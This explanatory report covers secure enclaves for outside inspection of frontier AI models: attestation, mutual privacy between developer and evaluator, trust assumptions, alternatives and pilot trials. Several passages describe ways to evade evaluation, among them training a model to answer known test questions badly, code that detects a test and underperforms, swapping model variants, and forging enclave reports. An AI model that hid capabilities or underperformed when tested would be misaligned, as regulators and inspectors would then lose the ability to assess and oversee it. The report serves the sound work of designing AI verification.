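# Structured access enclaves for inspecting frontier AI models, and whether they can reveal undeclared capabilities

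## What are a structured access enclave and the undeclared-capability limit?

A structured access enclave is a sealed, hardware-protected computing environment in which an outside inspector runs agreed tests on an AI model without receiving a copy of it. The idea comes from AI governance, where regulators and auditors want to know what the most capable AI systems can do, but the companies that build those systems do not want to hand them over. The undeclared-capability limit is a weakness of any such inspection. Inspectors examine only the models that a developer submits, and their tests may fail to bring out some of what those models can do. A clean result therefore cannot, by itself, show that the developer has no dangerous abilities in those models or elsewhere. Neither phrase is an established term. Researchers discuss the enclave under names such as "double-blind evaluation" or "confidential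 computing", and the limit as the difficulty of proving a negative.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day across many tasks. Each is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

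*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts outsiders' access to a model into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (intermediate values that the network computes on the way to an answer), its gradients (measures of how a small change in the inputs or weights would change the output), and the freedom to fine-tune it, or train it further. Documents, training data and the developer's own test results form a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Just short of full white-box access is "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. In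 the paper's comparison, it permits every other technique that full white-box access does. An enclave is one way to try to provide this level of access.

In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. They use an API, an interface that passes their requests to a model on the developer's own servers. Some government testers and non-profits have had more access.

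### What each side wants to keep secret

Developers have commercial and security reasons to protect their models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief could take the result by copying the files that hold the weights. Governments and companies also increasingly treat securing the weights as a matter of national security and a way to prevent misuse. A model's architecture is commercially valuable too, and a determined tester can work out parts of it from seemingly harmless output probabilities.

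Evaluators also have secrets to protect, though these have received less attention. A test question stops being useful once a model has trained on it, because a right answer may then reflect memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. An evaluator who tests through the developer's API sends every question to the developer in plain text. The developer may promise to keep no logs, but the evaluator cannot check. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private set. Some questions are also dangerous if they leak, since a good test of a model's cyber-attack skills may contain harmful material.

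A developer could also cheat on the tests. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software used the steering wheel's position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to infer whether an official test was under way, and weakened the emission controls when it was not. Volkswagen could do this because the details of the test procedure were public. They point out that cheating would be easier for an AI developer, which usually knows when tests are taking place and keeps control of the system throughout.

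Bucknall and colleagues state the resulting problem formally. Let P_M be the information that the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. A model's internals fall in P_M ∩ R_E whenever an evaluator wants to inspect them. The evaluator's test questions can fall in P_E ∩ R_M even though the owner has no real need to read them. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the simplest way to get it is to watch everything the evaluator does.

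Some people will object to secret tests because outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't read. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, or that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. That seems workable, though outsiders would then have to trust the accreditor. Another of their options, a neutral intermediary who sees both the model and the questions, also seems workable but would require trust in the intermediary.

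### From structured transparency to enclaves

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the worry about intermediaries the recursive oversight problem, in which an overseer who sees everything becomes another party who could misuse the information. The paper also describes the copy problem, in which whoever receives information can do as they like with it afterwards, and the bundling problem, in which it is hard to share one fact without sharing others attached to it. For example, a driver's licence that proves a person's age also reveals their address.

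Their term for the remedy, structured transparency, describes a system to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog is a low-tech instance, since it reports on the explosives in a bag and on nothing else in there. The framework has five components, which carry over to the inspection of a model fairly directly:

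- Input privacy: the test runs on weights and questions that the other side cannot read.
- Output privacy: nobody can work backwards from the result to the weights or the questions.
- Input verification: the model under test is the one that the developer says it is.
- Output verification: the result comes from the agreed test, run as agreed.
- Flow governance: no party can change the arrangement alone.

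The 2020 paper lists secure enclaves among the tools for input privacy, alongside purely mathematical methods such as homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic encryption computes on data without decrypting it, but required heavy computation even for simple tasks. The paper's examples came from medicine, energy and credit scoring. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applied the framework to AI models and added an "edit problem", which is that a recipient cannot tell whether someone has altered a model since its audit.

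*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is about how to release AI systems safely. It starts from the observation that a model is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use without owning. Structured access lets people use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild or modify it. It relies on controls on use (who may do what with the model) and controls on modification and reproduction. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through an interface, was an early example.

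Shevlane argues for going beyond selective disclosure by citing a case in which it failed. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction, while the rest could not use it at all. Withholding the code could not give users just enough knowledge to use the model well.

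Shevlane wrote mainly about customers, though he suggested that academics might run tests on a private model at arm's length. Researchers have since applied the term to inspection. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives a taxonomy of structured access for evaluators that covers their access to the model, the information they receive about it and the time they have.

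Structured access through an API protects the developer's model, which stays on the developer's servers, but the evaluator's questions must be sent there too. An enclave changes whose machine the two sides must trust. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the underlying technology, confidential computing, as running work inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that shields data and code from the rest of the system. The technology combines encrypted memory, narrow channels in and out, and attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software is running. Both sides put their secrets in, and only an agreed result comes out. Trask and colleagues' 2026 paper calls this kind of test a double-blind evaluation. The UN board's brief describes the same arrangement but warns that its confidentiality is probably not secure against every state.

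### Two questions an inspector can ask

Evaluation measures what a model can do, while verification checks whether a claim about the model or its developer's conduct is true. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, which focuses on treaties, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. The same idea applies to a company and its regulator.

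A careful evaluation might establish that a model gives no useful help with building a pathogen, but verification is needed to establish whether that is the model the company sells and whether the company has others. An enclave has a part in both, since the test score is an evaluation and the guarantee that the score came from this test on this model is a verified claim.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks down what full verification would take. A Prover, such as a company or a state, declares the large computing clusters it owns and what it uses them for, and a Verifier checks those declarations. "Large-scale" use means thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. The Verifier aims to check that declared uses comply with the rules and to rule out undeclared uses. Each goal has two subgoals.

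| Goal | Subgoal | What a violation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared uses comply | 1.A: the declarations are accurate | The developer did not train or run the model in the way it reported |
| | 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the required properties | An honest declaration lists training data that the rules forbid |
| 2. No undeclared uses exist | 2.A: the use of known clusters is fully accounted for | A known data centre runs a training job that nobody reported |
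| | 2.B: no hidden clusters exist | A state trains a model in a data centre that it never disclosed |

If all four subgoals hold, every large-scale use of AI computing complies with the rules. If one fails, the other three do not help much, because a Prover that wants to cheat will violate whichever subgoal gives it the best chance of going undetected. Baker and colleagues conclude that a whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, though they note an exception for small violations that add up across several.

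An evaluation inside an enclave belongs mainly to subgoal 1.B and tests the properties of a declared model. Baker and colleagues note that someone could have a perfect set of evaluations and still not know about hidden models that should undergo them.

### The undeclared-capability limit

Here, an undeclared capability is an ability that is relevant to the rules but that the developer has not reported, whether or not the developer knows about it. Baker and colleagues' declarations concern computing, so a company could account honestly for every chip it owns and still have a model that can do something nobody has noticed.

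Harack and colleagues explain why undeclared capabilities are hard to rule out. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks one, it may have to supply a great deal of varied evidence, and the Verifier may still reasonably doubt the claim. Declared objects are comparatively easy to check because their number is limited, but there is no list of undeclared objects to work through. Applied to models, the undeclared-capability limit means that inspecting declared models cannot by itself show that no undeclared capability exists.

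"Undeclared" covers three rather different situations.

1. The capability is in the declared model, and the test does not bring it out. Suppose a developer learns which biology questions an inspector will ask and trains its model to answer those questions badly. The model passes, with the knowledge still in it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) names this kind of training as a particular reason to keep tests secret. It can also happen with nobody cheating: Casper and colleagues point to harmful dormant capabilities that surface only after fine-tuning.

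2. The capability belongs to another version or configuration of the model. Trask and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. That episode was about flattering scores and had nothing to do with danger, but an inspector who received one of the 27 would have learned little for certain about the rest. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer could swap versions between the test and the release, and that versions without safety training generally exist even where the company never sells them. The same weights can also do better with a more elaborate procedure for generating answers.

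3. The capability belongs to a model that the developer never submitted. Baker and colleagues mention large deployments that the public never sees, such as disinformation farms and cyber-attack operations. A model that a state trains and uses only for hacking has no website and no API, so an inspector has nothing to test and perhaps no reason to suspect that it exists.

These situations fall under different subgoals in Baker and colleagues' scheme. A capability hidden in the declared model is a failure at 1.B, the subgoal for which the enclave is used. A model that nobody submitted falls under 2.A or 2.B, depending on whether the developer trained it in a known data centre or a secret one. The other version is harder to place. If the developer passes it off as the declared model, the declaration is false and checks under subgoal 1.A should catch it. But a variant made by briefly fine-tuning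 a declared model, and then used on a small scale, may never involve thousands of chips for months, in which case it falls below the scheme's threshold for declaration.

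## How does an enclave let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights, and what must each side trust?

Anyone who runs an ordinary computer can read its memory and change its programs. Whichever side hosted the test could therefore cheat the other, and renting a machine from a cloud company would only add a third party who could cheat. Trask and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on double-blind evaluation, divide these abuses into breaches of privacy, where the operator looks at the data, and breaches of veracity, where the operator runs a different program and returns false results.

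An enclave protects against both, up to a point. Trask and colleagues claim that the company operating the machine can no longer cheat without help from the company that made the chip. They do not claim that the enclave removes the need for trust.

### How a chip shows which software it is running

The maker of an enclave-capable processor, such as Intel or AMD, burns unique secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys of its genuine chips. An outsider can then confirm remotely that a signature came from a genuine chip, provided the chip's secrets have not leaked.

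Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts into main memory. The chip keeps this key in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An operator who took out the memory modules would find only encrypted data. However, Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the operator can still observe the enclave's pattern of memory use ("TEE" is short for trusted execution environment).

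Early enclaves held a single program and had little memory. Newer ones have room for AI work because they protect an entire virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, and these have their own memory outside the main processor's control. Nvidia's H100, an early GPU with a confidential mode, has its own key, produces its own attestation, and can encrypt the data it exchanges with the main processor.

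Encryption is of little use if the software inside the enclave is malicious or insecure. If it included a remote-login service, for example, an administrator could log in after everyone had checked the machine and change the program. Enclave software therefore supports no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its applications can send messages out only in tightly limited ways, if at all. Attestation gives the users evidence that the machine is running this stripped-down software.

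A computer starts up in layers. Firmware loads first, then the core of the operating system, then the application. In an enclave, each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The hardware folds each new hash into a running value. In a typical scheme, if m_(i−1) is the value so far, L_i is the next layer and H is the hash function, then

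m_i = H(m_(i−1) ‖ H(L_i))

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If someone alters a layer or loads the layers in a different order, the final value comes out different.

The chip signs this value, called a measurement, along with other data to produce the attestation report. This data includes a nonce, a random number that the user has just generated and sent. Without it, an operator could save a report from an honest session and present it again later while running something else. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup. Users encrypt their secrets to this key, so only the software described in the report can decrypt them, even if another machine has obtained a valid report.

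*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out the exchange formally. At startup the enclave generates a public key pk and a private key sk. A developer who is satisfied with the report computes (k, c) ← Encapsulate(pk), which produces a new encryption key k and an encrypted copy of it, c. The developer encrypts the model with k and sends it along with c. Only the enclave holds sk, so only the enclave can recover k from c and decrypt the model. The inspector encrypts the questions in the same way.

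### Matching the hashes to readable code

A measurement alone is a long number that shows users the enclave is running some fixed software, but not what that software does. Reproducible builds let users link the measurement to source code that people can read. A build turns source code into the file that a machine runs. If the source is public and the build is fully deterministic, anyone can repeat it, get a bit-for-bit identical file, and compute the same hash. Users can do this themselves or leave it to someone they trust. Trask and colleagues note that a single honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

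According to Gloria Z, most software is not fully reproducible, because details of the particular machine or session end up in the build. A common substitute is a trusted build service, which certifies that a given file came from given source code, but this requires trusting the service. In a 2026 pilot, outside evaluators tested one of Google's models (Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Outsiders could not independently reproduce the individual builds of the pilot's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input.

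Each user now has a list of expected hashes and a fresh report. They check that the report's signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the report contains their own nonce, that the firmware is recent enough, and that every measurement matches the list. If any check fails, they send nothing.

Software can automate this refusal. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a preview standard from the company OPAQUE for sending a developer's encrypted weights to a customer's machine. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and responds with attestation from its processor and, if the developer requires it, its GPU. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, the freshness of the evidence and whether any keys have been revoked. It then ties the decryption key to that launch of the software,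 and withholds the key if anything doesn't match. The public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the GPU's cryptographic checks, so passing it shows that the logic works but does not test the hardware.

### Why two users need more than one does

These measures protect a user from the operator of the machine. A hospital that analyses patient records in a rented enclave needs nothing more, because it owns the records and chose the program. An AI evaluation puts two users in the same enclave, each with secrets to keep from the other. Memory encryption does not protect them from each other, because programs inside the enclave work on decrypted data. The inspector's grading program could copy the weights into its results file, and the developer's program could send the inspector's questions to the developer.

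The standard illustration of the remedy is the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave running a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check that the measurement matches it, and only then send their balances. Computer scientists call this secure multi-party computation. It works because both sides have agreed on every line of the code and only the numbers are secret.

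Joint approval applies this idea to AI. Each side submits its code, the other reads it, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial in 2024 that worked this way. Both organisations signed all the code without seeing each other's data, but the model's architecture was fully visible. That was harmless because the model was GPT-2, which was already public. The developer of an unreleased commercial model would probably refuse this arrangement because the inference code (the program that runs the model) contains trade secrets. An inspector may also be reluctant to share grading code that shows what it is looking for.

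Trask and colleagues offer a way for each side to approve code that it cannot fully read. Programs are built from elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which reveal nothing secret on their own. Public AI libraries like PyTorch supply these operations, and the secret part of an architecture is how the developer combines them. The developer may therefore black out sensitive lines if they call only operations from an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave or leave it where something else would send it out. A software tool checks the hidden lines and attests that they comply. The inspector can black out parts of the grading code on the same terms.

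The allow-list works only if the developer has written the model's code using public operations. In the 2026 pilot, removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code went in without inspection or an allow-list. The evaluator knew this and accepted it.

A more serious weakness is that an allow-list controls where data can go but does very little to show whether the hidden calculation is genuine. A developer could use only permitted arithmetic to make a program detect a test and answer it badly, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Redaction therefore protects the inspector's questions well, but gives the inspector less assurance about the model's answers than open code would. The agreed results can also leak information, and how much they leak depends on how deeply the inspector wants to look.

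### One test, from launch to shutdown

This invented example follows the steps that Trask and colleagues propose. A company called Larkfield has built a new model. A government institute has 300 unpublished questions about handling dangerous pathogens and wants to know how many the model can answer usefully. Larkfield gathers the weights and inference code, and the institute gathers the questions and a grading program. They agree that only a percentage will leave the enclave and that both will receive it.

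The institute rents a GPU enclave from a cloud company. Hosting the enclave gives the institute one privilege, the power to switch it off. The enclave starts up with a minimal operating system and PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined that handles the exchange of code and approvals.

Each side sends a nonce and gets back a signed report. Larkfield's engineer finds that one hash is wrong because the institute accidentally launched the enclave with an older graphics driver than the one they agreed on. Nobody has uploaded anything yet, so the mistake only delays them by an afternoon. The institute relaunches the enclave with the right driver, and this time both sides find that every measurement matches.

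Larkfield then provides a mock model, which uses the same input and output format as the real one but returns gibberish. The institute uses it to debug its grading program. When the program works, both sides encrypt their files and send them to the enclave. Larkfield has blacked out forty lines of inference code that would reveal the architecture, and the institute has blacked out the part of its grading code that defines a useful answer. The tool confirms that the hidden lines call only operations on the allow-list.

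Each side then reads what it can of the other's code. Larkfield's reviewer notices that the visible part of the grading program saves the model's full answers along with the score. The two sides had agreed on only a score, so Larkfield withholds approval until the institute removes the line that saves the answers and resubmits the program. Both sides then approve, which allows the enclave to run the test.

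The model gives useful answers to 21 of the 300 questions, and the enclave releases the figure 7%. The enclave then deletes its remaining files and shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key so that anything left in the machine's memory is unreadable. The test ends without the institute having held the weights or Larkfield having seen any of the questions.

### What the signed report proves

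In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave computes hashes of the model, the audit code and the audit data, then signs a statement that ties these hashes and the measurements of its own software to the result. Anyone who trusts the hardware can conclude that a genuine chip, started with known software, ran this code on this model and data to produce this result. If Larkfield later denied that its model had scored 7%, the hashes would prove that it had. They also guard against honest mistakes, such as filing one model's result under another model's name.

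The signature would be valid even if the test were worthless. Every hash would still have matched if all 300 questions had been about an irrelevant subject, such as baking bread. Gloria Z argues more generally that attestation establishes that a particular piece of software is running unaltered, but people still have to read and test the software to find out whether it does what it should.

The report also does not show that the tested model is the one in use. It identifies a file, and Larkfield may serve its customers from a different one. The machine's operator can also run a different model in a second enclave on the same machine, and the first enclave's report would not record it.

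Schnabl and colleagues' prototype shows how easily a tested model can differ from the deployed one. Their enclave had too little memory for the full version of Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, so they compressed it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Their protocol includes an attested preparation step, which proves that the compressed model came from the original by an agreed procedure, and they suggest that a developer could then deploy the original on the basis of the compressed model's audit. But on a general-knowledge exam, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%, while the uncompressed one on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. They attribute the gap to the compression and a difference in context size (how much text the model could take in at once). An inspector who tests only the weaker, compressed model could therefore miss dangerous abilities in the stronger one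 that the developer deploys.

Even the claim about which software ran depends on measuring the right things. If the measurement leaves out settings that the program reads at startup, an operator can use them to change the program's behaviour without changing any hash. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap when it audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, and she thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for a system to fail. The measurement also describes the software only at launch, and an attacker who later took control of the operating system could swap files. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, addresses part of this problem by first running a small program that enforces the approved settings, collects attestation from the GPUs and adds the outcome to the report.

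Hashing the weights needs similar care. For example, if the agreed method does not fix the order of the weights, a developer could produce two quite different models with the same hash without breaking any cryptography.

### What each side has to trust

Above all, both sides must trust that the chip maker built the hardware correctly, kept the chips' secrets and issued certificates only to real chips. Gloria Z calls the origin of the chips' keys the hardest part to accept. Anyone who can certify a key can produce a valid report for software that never ran, without owning a chip. An inspector given such a report would believe a made-up score. A developer would be worse off, because it would encrypt its weights to the forger's key and send them to the forger.

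The chip maker also supplies the lowest layers of software, which control the processor itself. They are closed-source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that users have to trust the company anyway, because it also signs the attestation. They add that the chip ties its firmware version to the signing key, which stops a machine from misreporting its version, and that every customer gets the same firmware, which stops an operator from using it against a chosen victim. The first two arguments seem right as far as one trusts the manufacturer. The third is weaker, because a flaw in the shared firmware still exposes whoever has the most valuable data, and a forged certificate can be aimed at one victim.

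The cloud operator has the machine in its building. Users don't have to trust the operator with their data, but they must trust it not to physically attack the hardware or conspire with the chip maker. That is fairly safe to assume in ordinary business, because a chip maker caught helping a cloud company spy on customers could lose many of them.

Trusting the enclave looks riskier when one company fills several roles. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that its services also signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators were relying on Google to confirm that the enclave was sound, while using that enclave to keep their questions from Google. But in principle anyone can run an attestation service, and in the 2024 trial Microsoft and Nvidia ran them.

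Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the protections of confidential-computing chips, and a valid signature does not show whether its signing key has been stolen. Guards, cameras and locked cages make it harder to reach the machine, and enclosures that detect or record tampering make it harder to tamper secretly. When someone discovers a flaw, the manufacturer can revoke the affected keys and issue new firmware, and users can refuse any machine below a minimum version. Gloria Z would treat every older version as insecure as soon as a fix comes out. These measures limit the damage from known flaws but not from a flaw that only the attacker knows, and revoking a key does not recover weights that someone has already copied.

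Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a false result less likely, but it makes a leak more likely because the developer's weights sit in several machines instead of one. Suppose three enclaves each have an independent 10% chance of being broken, and the inspector accepts a score only if all three agree. A forger must break all three, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%. A thief needs to break only one, and the chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The inspector might like that trade, but the developer probably would not.

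### Why rival states are a harder case

Commercial enclaves are designed to resist an opponent who wants to cut corners without spending much or risking legal action. A state that is secretly breaking a treaty has more to gain and far more to spend. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models and thinks companies and AI safety institutes could use it at scale now. He would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's recap of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, similarly concludes that attestation from hardware in an adversary's own data centre is probably not enough on its own against states.

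Suppose one country wants to inspect a model in another country's data centre, which uses chips designed by the inspecting country's companies. The host keeps the machines in its own building, under its own guards, and has as much time as it likes to tamper with them. The inspectors therefore have reason to fear that the host has extracted a key and is forging the reports. The host has reason to fear that the chip maker has given its government a way to read the weights. Addressing one fear leaves the other in place. The usual assumption that nobody colludes is also hard to defend, because a government may have leverage over its own chip makers and cloud companies.

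Inspecting the chips would not prove that they are free of backdoors. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that researchers have demonstrated manufacturing-stage backdoors that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to find. Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. For three decades, researchers tried to build electronic devices that both sides of a treaty could trust to examine warheads, but by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

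### Alternatives to commercial enclaves

Researchers have proposed three main replacements for cases in which the two sides cannot agree on a chip maker.

| Approach | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial enclave | The chip maker, its firmware, and no collusion with the operator | Under 5% extra computing on a GPU, by Nvidia's figure | On sale, but unsuited to the largest models |
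| Jointly vetted chips | A design that both have examined, and a factory that followed it | New chips, and perhaps replacement of existing ones | Open designs exist for some security components |
| Isolated clusters | Their own hardware, simple optical parts and physical guards | Target below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Historically many orders of magnitude more computing than running the model | Research, improving quickly |

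Trask and colleagues take the commercial figure from an Nvidia technical blog. Schnabl and colleagues are more pessimistic, expecting even a production system on GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. Their own prototype ran without a GPU and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with $2.61 for the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 for an ordinary GPU. Most of the expense came from doing without a GPU, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the price. Model size is another obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current systems as typically unsuitable for large-scale work on the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

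#### Jointly vetted chips

The most direct solution would be a chip that both sides trust. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers would need open, heavily reviewed designs for the security features and a way to scan a finished chip and check it against its design. The makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt the designs, and owners might have to replace insecure chips they already have.

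Gloria Z expects rivals to come to trust shared security hardware as they trust cryptography and Linux, because everyone can inspect it. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security components, and some of these have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. Cankaya thinks the field should give shared security hardware a much lower priority, because AI hardware takes years to develop and nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip has no backdoor.

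They disagree mainly about manufacturing. An open design lets both sides look for mistakes in the plans, but they still have to check that the factory followed them, and Gloria Z concedes that fabrication remains opaque. Open designs seem well worth having for agreements between companies, but Cankaya's scepticism looks justified for rival states in the next few years.

#### Isolated clusters

Cankaya would have each side use its own chip instead of sharing one. His secure evaluation room, inside the inspected party's data centre, contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware, software and suppliers. The inspected state trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Only a few optical fibres connect the room to the outside.

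Fibre splitters copy each input to all three clusters. A splitter can be as simple as two glass strands fused together, so both sides can check under a microscope that it contains no electronics. The clusters run the same computation and compare their answers. If the answers match, the result leaves through a relay belonging to the inspected state, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back again to remove anything hidden in the beam. Another splitter sends a copy back to the inspectors' device, which can confirm that the relay has not altered the answer. If the answers differ, nothing leaves, and the two states investigate.

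A spy could exploit even that, because a malicious cluster can block a result by deliberately giving a wrong answer, and the missing result gives someone outside one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. He considers even a few leaked bits potentially serious, since the clusters handle weights and customers' data.

The clusters must also produce identical answers, which AI systems don't do by default. Computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and eventually a different word in the answer. Researchers have built prototypes that control for this.

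It may also be hard to find three independent suppliers of powerful AI chips. Cankaya proposes trusting small, simple processors that each side makes for itself, and having them send the heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips. When checking a calculation that the inspected state says it has already done, the claimed answer stays on the small processor, so a compromised AI chip has no access to the answer it would have to fake. An evaluation with new questions has no claimed answer to hide, so it would have to rely on agreement among the three clusters. That agreement would be weaker evidence if all three used AI chips from the same factory.

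Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so the arrangement does not have to be perfect. Such a state will hold back if p × C > G, where p is the chance of getting caught, C is what it would lose if caught, and G is what it expects to gain. Several imperfect defences can together make p large enough. His cost figures are targets for a whole monitoring system, which would include the room and which nobody has built yet.

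Harack prefers a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The inspected state would first publish cryptographic commitments, which let inspectors check later that its data haven't changed without revealing them, and would then bring the data to the neutral site for testing. A neutral site makes it easier for the inspectors to guard against tampering, but the state has to send its weights outside its own facilities. Cankaya rules that out even for encrypted weights, and a state that regards its best model as a military secret would probably agree with him. Harack expects a more complete verification system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

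#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights, run the model, and attach a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone could check the proof on their own computer without having to trust a chip maker.

The obstacle has been that producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, several groups have been closing this gap over the past two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years. Cankaya keeps them as a fallback that would replace his guarded room if they matured.

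However, they would not fully replace an enclave, because they keep the weights secret but not the inspector's questions. The developer needs the questions in readable form to run the model and produce the proof. Homomorphic encryption could in principle hide the questions too, but Gloria Z finds that researchers generally consider enclaves the more practical way to run a model on private inputs.

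## What have trials of enclave evaluation shown?

Trials have shown that two organisations can run a test in an enclave without handing each other their files, at least when both want the test to succeed. They have not shown that such a test can find a dangerous ability. OpenMined ran a first pilot in 2024 with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025, Cambridge researchers built the prototype described in *Attestable Audits*. In August 2026, Google announced two pilots on one of its commercial models.

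| | 2024 pilot | 2025 prototype | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts for each of three public benchmarks | Unpublished safety prompts |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud | One Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |
| Real secrets at stake | None | None | The weights and the prompts |
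| Published measurements | Time taken | Cost, speed and scores | None |

### The 2024 pilot

In the 2024 pilot, Anthropic used GPT-2, a small, old open model, in place of its unreleased models. The institute replaced its confidential tests with five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. Five questions are too few to measure a model's knowledge of biology, but the organisers mainly wanted to know how two organisations would agree on a test and how long it would take them.

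Each organisation kept its real file and a mock version on its own small cluster of servers. A researcher wrote the test code against the mock versions and submitted it for joint approval, with rules on what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run. Only that researcher received the result.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code. Trask and colleagues concluded that future work should concentrate on the human process, since ordinary engineering could shorten the automated steps. Participants also complained about too much technical detail and asked for something like the padlock icon that marks a secure website.

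The 28 minutes is probably too low an estimate for a real evaluation. It appears to exclude the time staff spent getting any permissions they needed from their own organisations before the call, and reviewers had little reason to argue over a public model and five public questions.

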